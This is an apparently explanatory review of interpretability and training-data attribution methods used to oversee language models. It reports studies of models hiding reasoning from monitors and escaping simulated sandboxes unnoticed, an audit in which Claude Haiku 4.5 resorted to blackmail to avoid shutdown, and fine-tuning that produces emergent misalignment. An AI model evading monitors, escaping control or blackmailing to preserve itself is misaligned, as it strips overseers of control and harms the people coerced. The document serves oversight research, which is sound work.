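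The institute used explicit instructions to test whether models can hide their reasoning, and its report gives no figures for how often they do so in ordinary use. Training on mutual information targets what a model tends to write, so it could help even with a model that is able to leave reasoning out. But the largest model that Anwar and colleagues trained was GPT-OSS-120B, which is far less capable than Astra, and they have not established whether the gains survive further training or deliberate evasion.

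Monitoring only a model's actions is not yet a full substitute for reading its reasoning. In the weakest of the institute's simulated sandboxes (environments that limit what a program can reach), the monitor had access to the models' actions but not their reasoning. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, and the monitor caught almost all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

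Another option is to read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In the tests with harmful requests, Anwar and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations at the point where the monitor stopped reading. On all three sets, the classifier predicted unsafe responses better than the Qwen monitor, which read the text, before and after the training. On HarmBench, its balanced accuracy after the training was 80.2%, compared with 74.6% for the monitor.

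## Finding the parts of a network that produce an output

A classifier trained on a model's activations, like the one that predicted unsafe responses in the tests above, shows that the activations contain information about the output, but not that the model uses that information. To find out which parts of a network produce an output, researchers change parts of the network and see how the output changes.

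Most language models are transformers, which have two main kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one word to another. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), layers of simple units called neurons, process the information at each word. Every component adds its result to a running total, and the model uses the final total to score each possible next word. A component's activation is the number or list of numbers it produces on a given prompt.

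### Activation patching

In the earlier experiment, researchers copied an activation from a run on "The managers" into a run on "The manager". This method is called activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers save one component's activation from a run on "The Louvre is in", copy it into the run on "The Colosseum is in", and measure how far the scores shift from "Rome" towards "Paris". They repeat this for every component of interest.

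Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the effect of a component n in Pearl's notation:

effect of n = L(x | do(n = n(x′))) − L(x)

Here x is the original prompt, x′ is the other prompt, n(x′) is the saved activation, and L is a score that measures the behaviour. The patch is an intervention because it cuts the component off from its usual inputs, while everything downstream runs as normal. The calculation is deterministic until the model picks a word, so the result also shows whether the scores on this prompt depend counterfactually on the component. Averaging the result over many pairs of prompts gives an average causal effect.

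The choice of replacement changes what the experiment measures. Suppose a component's activation is 5 on the Colosseum prompt, 4 on the Louvre prompt and 1 on average over ordinary text, and the score for "Rome" rises by one point for each unit of activation:

| Replacement | New activation | Change in the score for "Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −5 |
| Average over ordinary text | 1 | −4 |
| Value on the Louvre prompt | 4 | −1 |

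Replacing the component's activation with zero makes the component look five times as important as replacing it with the Louvre value does. Most of the activation reflects something the two prompts share, perhaps that both are about a landmark, and only one unit of it reflects which landmark. Taking the replacement values from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead pick out the components that track the language.

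Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to take replacement activations from a second prompt because this lets researchers vary one fact and hold the rest constant. It also tends to keep activations closer to values the model normally produces. Zero has no special meaning for most components, and even the average activation may never occur. Mueller gives the example of two neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle, so their average is at the centre, where no activations lie.

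The direction of the patch matters too. Copying the Louvre activation into the Colosseum run tests whether the original Colosseum activation is necessary for "Rome", while copying the Colosseum activation into the Louvre run tests whether that activation is sufficient. If either of two heads is enough to produce "Rome", the necessity test finds neither of them and the sufficiency test finds both. If the model needs both heads, the results are reversed.

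Heimersheim and Nanda also describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then combines the two words. When the second prompt is random words, the necessity test finds the head, the neuron and both words. The sufficiency test finds only the neuron, because its saved activation already reflects all the earlier steps.

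### Attribution patching

Each patch requires a separate run of the model. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, therefore proposed estimating all the effects at once from a gradient:

estimated effect of n = (n(x′) − n(x)) × ∂L/∂n, with the derivative taken at n(x)

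This is the first-order (straight-line) approximation to the effect of the patch. Two ordinary runs provide the activations, and one backward pass provides every derivative.

The approximation fails badly when a unit is saturated, meaning that its output has levelled off. Suppose the output is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The weight an attention head gives to one word follows a curve of this shape when only that word's representation changes. Let z be 8 on the original prompt and −2 on the other:

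Patching: σ(−2) − σ(8) = 0.1192 − 0.9997 ≈ −0.880
Attribution patching: (−2 − 8) × 0.000335 ≈ −0.003

The estimate is about 260 times too small because the curve is almost flat at z = 8. The estimate for the reverse patch starts from the other prompt, where the slope is 0.105, and gives 1.05, which is much closer to the true 0.880.

Cancellation causes a different failure. A component can affect the output directly and also through later components, and the two effects may nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.95, the total is 0.05. A gradient that overstates the indirect effect by 5% gives an estimated total of 0.0025, one-twentieth of the true value.

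Kramár and colleagues correct for both failures in a method called AtP\*. To handle saturation, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. To handle cancellation, they repeat the backward pass, removing one layer's contribution to the gradient each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates. They recommend then patching the components with the largest estimates, which exposes any false alarms. Important components with small estimates are harder to catch, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on the largest effect they could have missed.

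### How closely the estimates match

Early evidence that the estimates agree with real patches was mixed. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found the estimates useful for identifying circuits, which are sets of components that together perform a task. But they explained only 27% of the variance in the effects of patching the connections between components. They were also about twice as large as the true effects, whereas the estimate in the saturation example was too small.

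Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the two methods on 14 combinations of model and task. The average error on the five components with the largest true effects ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects.

Attribution patching can rank components more accurately than its errors in effect size suggest. On factual questions, its estimates for Gemma-2-2B had an error of 52%, yet their rank correlation of 0.72 was the highest reported. The lowest was 0.35, for a Pythia model. Even a good overall ranking can misplace an important component. In GPT-2, one attention head had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th and understated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

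One remedy is to average the gradient along the line from the old activation to the new one, as integrated gradients do for a model's inputs. With five evenly spaced points, this gives −0.892 in the saturation example, close to the true −0.880. But doing this separately for every component takes a lot of computation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a variant that takes less computation because it moves the whole input from one prompt to the other and scores all components together. The other components change along the way, so the scores no longer converge on the effect of patching one component alone. *RelP* (2025) keeps the single backward pass but replaces the gradient with coefficients from another attribution method.

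Zhang and Wang instead add the second-order term that the straight-line approximation leaves out. With δ for the change in activation and H for the matrix of second derivatives, the corrected estimate is:

δ · ∂L/∂n + ½ δᵀHδ

They find that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Fixes based only on the component therefore can't work well.

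In the saturation example, the corrected estimate is still only −0.020, because the curve's second derivative at z = 8 is also tiny. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps and correcting each one gives −0.95. The table shows the percentage errors Zhang and Wang reported on real models. In the name task, a model completes text like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary".

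| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected once | Corrected in five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Not run |

On factual questions, even the better corrections leave most of the error. Integrated gradients would have taken about 25 days per task on one graphics processor for the Llama model.

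Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term to flag first-order estimates that may be unreliable. They divide the size of the term by the size of the estimate and flag any ratio above 0.3. The ratio in the saturation example is 5. On Pythia-410M, this test caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and most of those were false alarms.

Real patches can also improve the estimates for components that haven't been patched. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2, and that errors on a single prompt tend to have the same sign. Its method patches a sample of components with small, medium and large estimates, then shifts every unpatched estimate by the sample's median error. It uses the remaining computing time to patch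 the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when the same computing time went entirely to patching the components with the largest estimates. On Qwen3-32B, it was 14% to 18% lower, with only about 1% of the neurons patched.

The sample has to be representative. When the researchers used errors from only the largest estimates to shift the others, accuracy got worse in eight of nine settings. Corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in average effects by at least 75% on factual questions, but raised it by 52% for one model on the name task.

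All of these comparisons involve small components, such as heads and neurons. Kramár and colleagues were less confident that the approximation would hold for whole layers, where a patch makes a larger change. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of robot-control models, supports their caution. Attribution patching of layers predicted a larger positive effect for one type of change to the robot's instructions than for any other type, but the effect measured by real patching was negative.

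### Self-repair

Even an exact patch can understate what a component does, because later components may compensate for its loss. Kevin Wang and colleagues reported in 2022 that, in the name task in GPT-2, certain attention heads, which they called name movers, copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When they disabled these heads, other heads that normally contributed little copied the name instead.

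The replacement is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 study in which later components compensated for about 70% of the loss. If a head normally adds 2 points to the score for "Mary" and its backups add back 1.4 when it is removed, the measured loss is only 0.6 points.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The loss of 0.6 is the total effect of disabling the head, while the 2 points are its direct effect, which measures what the head does in normal operation. An overseer who disables a component and sees the unwanted behaviour continue can't conclude that the component played no part in it.

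Direct effects are easy to compute, but Kramár and colleagues point out that they are zero for any component that works entirely through later ones, so reporting only direct effects would not solve the problem. Self-repair also makes a component's direct and indirect effects work in opposite directions, which makes attribution patching prone to cancellation errors.

### Redundant causes and broken chains

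Mueller argues that these are general weaknesses of any method that tests for counterfactual dependence one component at a time. Philosophers illustrate the problem, called preemption, with two children who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. Mueller classifies backup heads as a case of preemption. Patching can reveal the main head, at least when the backup only partly compensates for its loss, but it reveals the backup only after the main head has been removed.

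If two rocks hit a bottle at the same moment and either would have broken it alone, the breakage is overdetermined, and removing one rock doesn't change the outcome. Effects in networks come in degrees, but a similar problem arises when they level off. Suppose two neurons can each raise a third neuron's activation from 0 to 0.9 alone, and together they raise it to 1. Removing either lowers the activation by 0.1, while removing both lowers it by 1. A researcher who removed neurons one at a time and ignored effects below 0.2 would leave both out of the circuit.

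It is unclear how often this happens. Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push in the same direction, their effects usually add up, so each component's effect can be measured. But researchers can often delete much of a network with little loss of performance, which suggests a lot of redundancy. Mueller also rejects the reply that missing a few components is acceptable, arguing that models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case a search would consistently miss the more redundant kinds.

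Testing every combination of components would be impossible in a large network. Mueller suggests removing the components already found and searching again, which can uncover backup components. When an output is overdetermined, researchers can search greedily for sets of components, or activate components that are normally off to test whether they are sufficient as well as necessary.

Counterfactual dependence also doesn't always hold across a chain of causes. In an example Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker wouldn't have ducked without the boulder and wouldn't have survived without ducking, but would have survived if there had been no boulder. In the same way, one neuron can strongly affect another that strongly affects the output, yet have almost no effect on the output. Dependence does hold across the chain if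 the middle step lies on every path between the two ends and the first step can bring about every value the middle step can take. Mueller thinks this is unlikely for individual neurons or heads, because so many paths run through a network.

A circuit built only from components that affect the output can leave out how the model forms its intermediate concepts. Earlier researchers traced how Pythia-70M continues numbered lists and found a component that detects sequences, but they found no inputs to it. Mueller repeated the search with that component's activation as the target instead of the output, and found a chain from detectors of single numbers, through detectors of number lists, to detectors of increasing sequences. However, a graph that includes every local dependence soon becomes too large to read.

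### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs record local dependences of this kind for one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds them with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs. The transcoder uses a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of the features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as Texas or the colour green.

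Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model. For a given prompt, the researchers fix its attention patterns at the values they had in the original model, along with the factors that rescale activations. They also add error terms for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. The direct effect of one feature on another is then linear, and the arrow from feature s to feature t has the weight

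a_s × ∂h_t/∂a_s

where a_s is the activation of s and h_t is the input to t. If s has an activation of 4 and each unit adds 0.5 to h_t, the weight is 2. This is how much h_t would fall if s were zero and all other features stayed the same. The arrows into a feature add up exactly to its input, so saturation can't distort them. What remains uncertain is whether the original model works in the same way as the replacement.

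The two models' matching outputs on the prompt are no evidence of this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the outputs match exactly because the error terms correct for everything the transcoder misses. Without these corrections, the best transcoder for an 18-layer test model gave the same most likely next word as the original model on only half of the test prompts.

Two scores measure how much of a graph relies on error terms, though both describe only the replacement model. The replacement score is the share of influence that can be traced from prompt to output through features alone. The completeness score gives partial credit for important features that have some unexplained inputs. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes an open-source tool for building the graphs, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

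*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the general objection that two mechanisms can produce the same outputs in every test and still work differently. Ameisen and colleagues give a possible example from a prompt about capital cities. An ordinary transcoder for each layer shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, while a cross-layer transcoder shows this as one step. If the original model also reinforces these features over several layers, the cross-layer transcoder's graph misrepresents how it works.

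Researchers therefore treat a graph as a set of hypotheses and test them by intervening on the original model. If a graph shows that a Texas feature leads a model to answer "Austin", they suppress that feature and activate one for California, and the answer changes to "Sacramento". Ameisen and colleagues ran similar tests on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which keeps the tens digit but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. Suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6.

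Across many pairs of features in the 2025 study, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the original model. One layer after a change, the replacement model responded much as the original did, but the differences grew with each further layer. The evidence therefore supports single arrows in the graph better than long chains of arrows.

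The researchers' method of adding up influence over several steps raises a further problem for long chains. They take the absolute value of each arrow's weight, rescale the weights of the arrows into each node so that they sum to 1, multiply along each path and add the paths together. Opposing paths therefore can't cancel, so a graph of Hall's example would give the boulder a positive influence on the hiker's survival.

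Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention patterns fixed both when they built the graphs and when they tested them with interventions, so neither step could detect influence that works by changing where the model attends. Later work has begun to break down attention in a similar way.

Interventions are also necessary because a feature's label is a poor guide to its effect. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that respond to text about green, promote words for green, and are active when a model answers a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature concerns the codes that computers use for colours, and suppressing it changed the answer to a question about the code for green.

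In a safety audit, Anthropic tested several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Strengthening one of them made the model resort to blackmail, while strengthening the others had no effect. That feature was also the only one whose downstream connections suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it.

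Such connections help only modestly in predicting which feature will change the model's answer. In each of ten groups of similar-looking features, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to rank that feature first. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.46 when it saw only examples of text that activated each feature, and 0.38 when it also saw the downstream connections.

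## Tracing a behaviour to training examples

An overseer who knows which parts of a network produce a behaviour may still want to know how the model learned it. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model (trains it further on a smaller data set) and it starts giving harmful advice. If the developer can find the examples responsible, removing or correcting them and training again may solve the problem. Methods for finding such examples are called training data attribution, and they use three different definitions of responsibility.

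### Leave-one-out, influence functions and Data Shapley

The most direct definition is a counterfactual. In leave-one-out retraining, the developer trains one model on the whole data set D and another on D without the example z:

effect of z = m(D) − m(D without z)

Here m is a measurement of the trained model, such as its rate of harmful answers. Every example needs its own training run, so nobody can do this for all of a large model's training data.

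Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the same difference without retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, derive the version used in machine learning. Training looks for parameters θ that minimise the average loss over N examples, where the loss ℓ measures how badly the model fits an example. Removing z lowers its weight in the sum by 1/N. The influence function takes the rate of change for a very small reduction in weight and assumes that the same rate holds all the way:

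effect of z ≈ −(1/N) ∇m(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

The terms, from right to left, are:

- ∇ℓ(z, θ), the gradient of the loss on z. It points towards parameters that fit z worse, which is where the parameters tend to drift once z no longer holds them back.
- H⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Where the loss curves sharply, the other examples keep the parameters nearly in place. Where it is flat, the parameters move a long way.
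- ∇m(θ), which gives the change in the measurement as the parameters move.

A small example is a model with one parameter that predicts the same number for everyone, trained on the values 1, 2, 3 and 6. With half the squared error as the loss, the best parameter is the mean, 3. The gradient of the loss on the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3 and the Hessian is 1, so removing the 6 should change the parameter by −3/4, to 2.25. Retraining without the 6 would actually give 2, the mean of the other three values. With a thousand examples instead of four, the estimated change would be only 0.1% too small.

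A network with d parameters has a Hessian with d² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of d³ operations, so researchers approximate the product H⁻¹∇ℓ instead. Because the Hessian may have no inverse, they also add a small constant λ to its diagonal, a step called damping.

Data Shapley gives each training example its Shapley value, with v(S) as the performance of a model trained on the subset S. *Bergson* (2026), which describes an open-source attribution library, notes that an exact calculation for N examples would take 2ᴺ training runs. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) explains that the original method instead estimates the values by sampling random orders of the examples, adding the examples one at a time, and stopping in each order once further examples make almost no difference to performance.

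### Two identical documents

Suppose a training set contains two identical documents, and either is enough to teach the model a certain behaviour. Leave-one-out retraining gives each document an effect of 0 because the other copy remains, even though removing both would remove the behaviour. Data Shapley averages a document's contribution over all the orders in which the documents can be added. Each document adds 1 if it comes before its copy and 0 if it comes after, so each gets 1/2. The behaviour is overdetermined, like the output of the "or" system, but here an absent document is left out of the training set, whereas an absent input in that system took a random value.

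Influence functions need an outcome that varies smoothly with the documents' weights. Let the probability of the behaviour be 1 − 0.01ʷ, where w is the total weight of the two copies. It is 0 with neither copy, 0.99 with one and 0.9999 with both. The slope at w = 2 is 0.00046, which gives:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Influence function, each copy | 0.0005 |
| Leave-one-out, each copy | 0.0099 |
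| Data Shapley, each copy | 0.5 |
| Actual effect of removing both copies | 0.9999 |

Adding the two influence scores to predict the effect of removing both documents would give about a thousandth of the true figure. *Bergson* explicitly states the assumption behind such sums, that the effect of removing a set is roughly the sum of its members' leave-one-out effects.

Shapley values add up to the total effect, but they don't give the effect of removing a single document. If two copies of a document produce a behaviour, each gets half the credit, even though deleting one would change almost nothing. Each copy's share also shrinks as the number of copies grows. Each of a thousand identical documents gets about 0.001, and could rank below a unique document that matters far less than the group. An overseer can avoid this by treating near-copies as a single player.

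No set of fixed scores can describe this example. If each copy alone produces the behaviour with a value of 1, fixed scores predict 2 for both together, but the correct value is still 1. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) therefore fit formulas that include products. The formula a + b − ab, where a and b are each 1 if the corresponding copy is present and 0 if it is absent, is right in all four cases. They tested the approach on small transformers that had to chain three additions, with 24 groups of training data, some redundant and some complementary. Fitted to the results for 1,024 of the 16.8 million possible subsets, their best formula predicted results for new subsets with 89% less error than fixed scores. The gain was smaller on a more ordinary task, fine-tuning a model on facts, where the share of variance explained rose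 from 58% to 67%.

### What influence functions estimate in deep networks

Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought influence functions into machine learning in 2017. The estimates match leave-one-out retraining well for models such as logistic regression, whose loss has a single minimum. In 2020, Samyadeep Basu and colleagues called the estimates fragile in neural networks, after finding that the estimates often predict retraining badly and that their accuracy depends on details such as the network's depth.

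Bae and colleagues traced the mismatch to five sources:

1. Retraining starts from random parameters, whereas the influence function starts from the trained ones. A network's loss has many minima, so the two can end in different places.
2. Damping penalises large movements of the parameters.
3. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Part of what retraining changes then comes from training for longer, which has nothing to do with z.
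4. The influence function follows a straight line where the true response curves.
5. The product H⁻¹∇ℓ is itself approximate.

The first three explained most of the mismatch on every task they tried, and the last two were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues don't regard the first three as errors. They argue that influence functions give accurate answers to a different question, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. Starting from the trained parameters θ₀, it looks for parameters θ that minimise

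average change in outputs − (1/N) ℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The middle term rewards the model for fitting z worse. The first and last terms hold its other predictions and its parameters near their current values. A high score therefore means that making this model forget z, with as little other change as possible, would also change the behaviour. A model trained without z might still have turned out the same. The score may be good enough for finding mislabelled examples, but a developer deciding whether to retrain needs to know what effect retraining without z would have. Researchers still use the effect of forgetting as a standard. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), for example, checks its estimates for groups of examples against that effect rather than against retraining.

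Roger Grosse and colleagues extended influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They used EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian with small blocks that are quick to invert. Influence was concentrated in a small share of the training text. In larger models, the influential passages were related to the prompt more by theme than by wording, and influence carried over between languages. But influence fell to nearly zero when a passage had the key phrases in the opposite order from the prompt and its completion. These findings concern the proximal response, since nobody could retrain such large models to check.

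Tests on smaller language models have given mixed results. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, report consistently poor results in most settings. They attribute this to approximation errors, fine-tuning that may not have converged, and the definition of influence functions, because a change in parameters need not change what a model does. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of the data to test whether examples with high influence scores matter. These examples were, on average, relevant to the output, but they didn't always contain the grammatical pattern or fact in question.

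### Retraining gives a distribution

Leave-one-out retraining is itself a noisy standard. Training starts from random parameters and processes the data in random order, so two runs on identical data give different models. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) finds that this randomness makes even the true effect of an example vary from run to run.

Suppose that removing one training example lowers the rate of harmful answers by 0.1 percentage points on average, and that the rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. With n runs that include the example and n that don't, the standard error of the difference in mean rates is 2√(2/n) points. Reducing it to 0.05 points, half the size of the effect, would take 3,200 runs of each kind.

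Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy", and that attribution should target the whole distribution of models that a data set can produce. An example's influence is then some measure of the difference between the distributions of models trained with and without it. The usual measure is the difference in means, but in a small regression task, the example whose removal moved the mean most was not the one whose removal changed the distribution most. Removing that second example shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more between runs. An overseer would care about such an example because it could determine whether a rare failure appears in one training run in a hundred or one in ten.

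The alternative is to fix the randomness. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the error of any prediction about retraining into two parts:

expected squared error = (prediction − average result)² + variance between runs

No attribution method can reduce the second part, because it doesn't come from the data. But if the starting parameters and the order of the data stay the same, the variance is zero, and it makes sense to ask how this particular model would have turned out without z. That is a question about counterfactual dependence, with the random seed as the noise term, and it is relevant to someone investigating a model already in use. The average causal effect, which is averaged over seeds, is relevant to a developer planning a new training run.

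Fixing the seed isn't always enough. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that some systems influence the data they later learn from. Removing an early example from such a system's training data changes the later examples too, so a calculation that uses only the recorded data misses part of the effect.

### The linear datamodeling score

Single removals are too noisy to test attribution methods, so researchers remove many examples at once. The linear datamodeling score, now the standard test, works as follows:

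1. Draw random subsets of the training data, for example by dropping 1% of the examples each time.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure the output of interest.
3. Predict the same outputs from the attribution scores, usually by adding up the scores of the examples in each subset.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements, and average it over many outputs.

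If a method ranked four subsets 1, 2, 3, 4 and retraining ranked them 1, 3, 2, 4, the score would be 0.8. A perfect method scores 1 and random guessing averages 0.

Noise between training runs lowers the score even for a perfect method. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that with R runs per subset, the ordinary correlation becomes

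measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

In this formula, λ is the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance that comes from the choice of subset. Their median estimates of λ imply these ceilings for a perfect method:

| Model and data | λ | 1 run | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 images | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
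| BERT, QNLI questions | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A score of 0.45 on CIFAR-10 could thus come from a nearly perfect method tested with one training run per subset, or from a mediocre method tested with many. Vary and colleagues estimate λ from as few as two runs per subset and correct the score for it. They reproduced the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer training runs.

The score is also a weak test of how a method handles redundant data. When each subset drops a random 1% of the examples, both copies in the two-document example are missing from only one subset in 10,000. A method could therefore assign zero influence to each copy with almost no reduction in its score.

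### Methods from 2024 and 2025

*MAGIC* calculates the influence function exactly, for a fixed seed, by differentiating through every step of training. When 1% of the data was dropped, its predictions for an image classifier had a correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a small language model, *MAGIC* reached 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. Part of the gap may arise because the earlier methods are designed to predict the average over seeds, and this test used only one seed.

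This result shows that the weak correlations of earlier methods came largely from how they approximated the derivative. The derivative itself works well for small random removals, but less well when 20% of the data is missing, because the response is nonlinear. For the two documents above, even an exact derivative would be 0.0005. *MAGIC* also takes three to five times as much compute as training the model for each output it explains, so explaining many outputs takes a lot of compute. Training also has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights must not change the derivative abruptly. One workaround is to start the analysis after a few hundred training steps, but then it can't trace anything to the data used in those earlier steps.

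Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, differentiating through training gives the same answer as the influence function after enough training, apart from movements in directions where the loss is flat. Unlike the classical derivation, their proof doesn't require the loss to have a single minimum. On a small regression task, the correlation between the two methods' answers reached about 90% late in training.

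Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid retraining by changing the value function. At each training step, the model updates its parameters on a small batch of examples. Their value for a subset of the batch is the improvement on some test text if only that subset had contributed to the update. An example's Shapley values, summed over all steps, give its score. To a first approximation, its value at one step is

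learning rate × (gradient of the loss on the test text · gradient of the loss on the example)

A second-order version also accounts for interactions between examples in a batch, so it divides the influence among near-copies in the same batch. It roughly doubles training time, while the first-order version adds almost none.

But each step starts from the parameters that earlier steps produced. If the first of two identical documents comes early in training and teaches the behaviour completely, the gradient on the test text is zero by the time the second arrives. The first document then gets all the credit and the second gets none, even though the model would have learned the behaviour from the second if the first had been deleted. These scores describe how learning happened in one run, not what would have happened on other data.

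Wang and colleagues tested their scores by training GPT-2 on the Pile, a large collection of text that its creators had already cleaned. About 16% of the passages had negative second-order values, and a model trained without them reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. Unlike measures of memorization, the scores also detect influence without copying. When a text covered a similar topic to a Wikipedia passage but shared none of its wording, the second-order score ranked the passage about 142nd of 320,000. The influence function ranked it 292nd, and a search for matching words ranked it about 20,900th.

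### Removing the data behind misaligned behaviour

Overseers mainly want to know whether removing the flagged data removes the behaviour. Several teams tested this in 2026, most of them on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad data from one narrow area, such as wrong medical advice or insecure code, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. They scored every example with influence functions, removed a fifth of the data, and retrained with 12 different seeds:

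| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
| The 20% with the most influence | 40% |
| The 20% with the least influence | Almost 55% |

The scores contain information about cause, since the two filtered sets differ by almost 15 points. But filtering barely reduced misalignment, and a likely reason is that the examples are redundant. Training on a random 5% of them, about 300, produced as much misalignment as training on all of them, so removing any fifth leaves far more than enough to produce it. The choice of examples mattered much more in small training sets, where one selection of 5% gave a misalignment rate of up to 60% and another only 20%.

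The ranking also depends on the model. Scores from two seeds of the same model had rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars and sometimes negative for advice about careers and education. Removing examples based on another model's scores changed OLMo's behaviour less than removing examples based on OLMo's own scores.

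Filtering is more effective when the bad examples are only part of the data. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, then removed half of the mixture in several ways:

| Method of choosing what to remove | Share of risky examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
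| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Similar change in activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe on activations | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0% |

The judge did best because bad financial advice looks bad to a reader. It loses that advantage when all the data is bad, as in the experiment with career advice, or when the examples that cause the behaviour look innocent. In the two middle rows, the method based on changes in activations removed slightly fewer bad examples than influence functions but left half as much misalignment, so counting the bad examples removed isn't enough to judge a method.

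Influence functions may do poorly partly because they trace a particular piece of text, and so favour training examples with similar wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead traces a direction in the model's activations, such as one that corresponds to "evil" answers. On four data sets that were half benign and half misaligned, filtering with this method changed the behaviour of Qwen2.5-7B more than filtering with ordinary influence functions, for the same amount of computing. A simpler method, which only measures how strongly each example activates the direction, was 20 times faster and often did about as well as influence functions.

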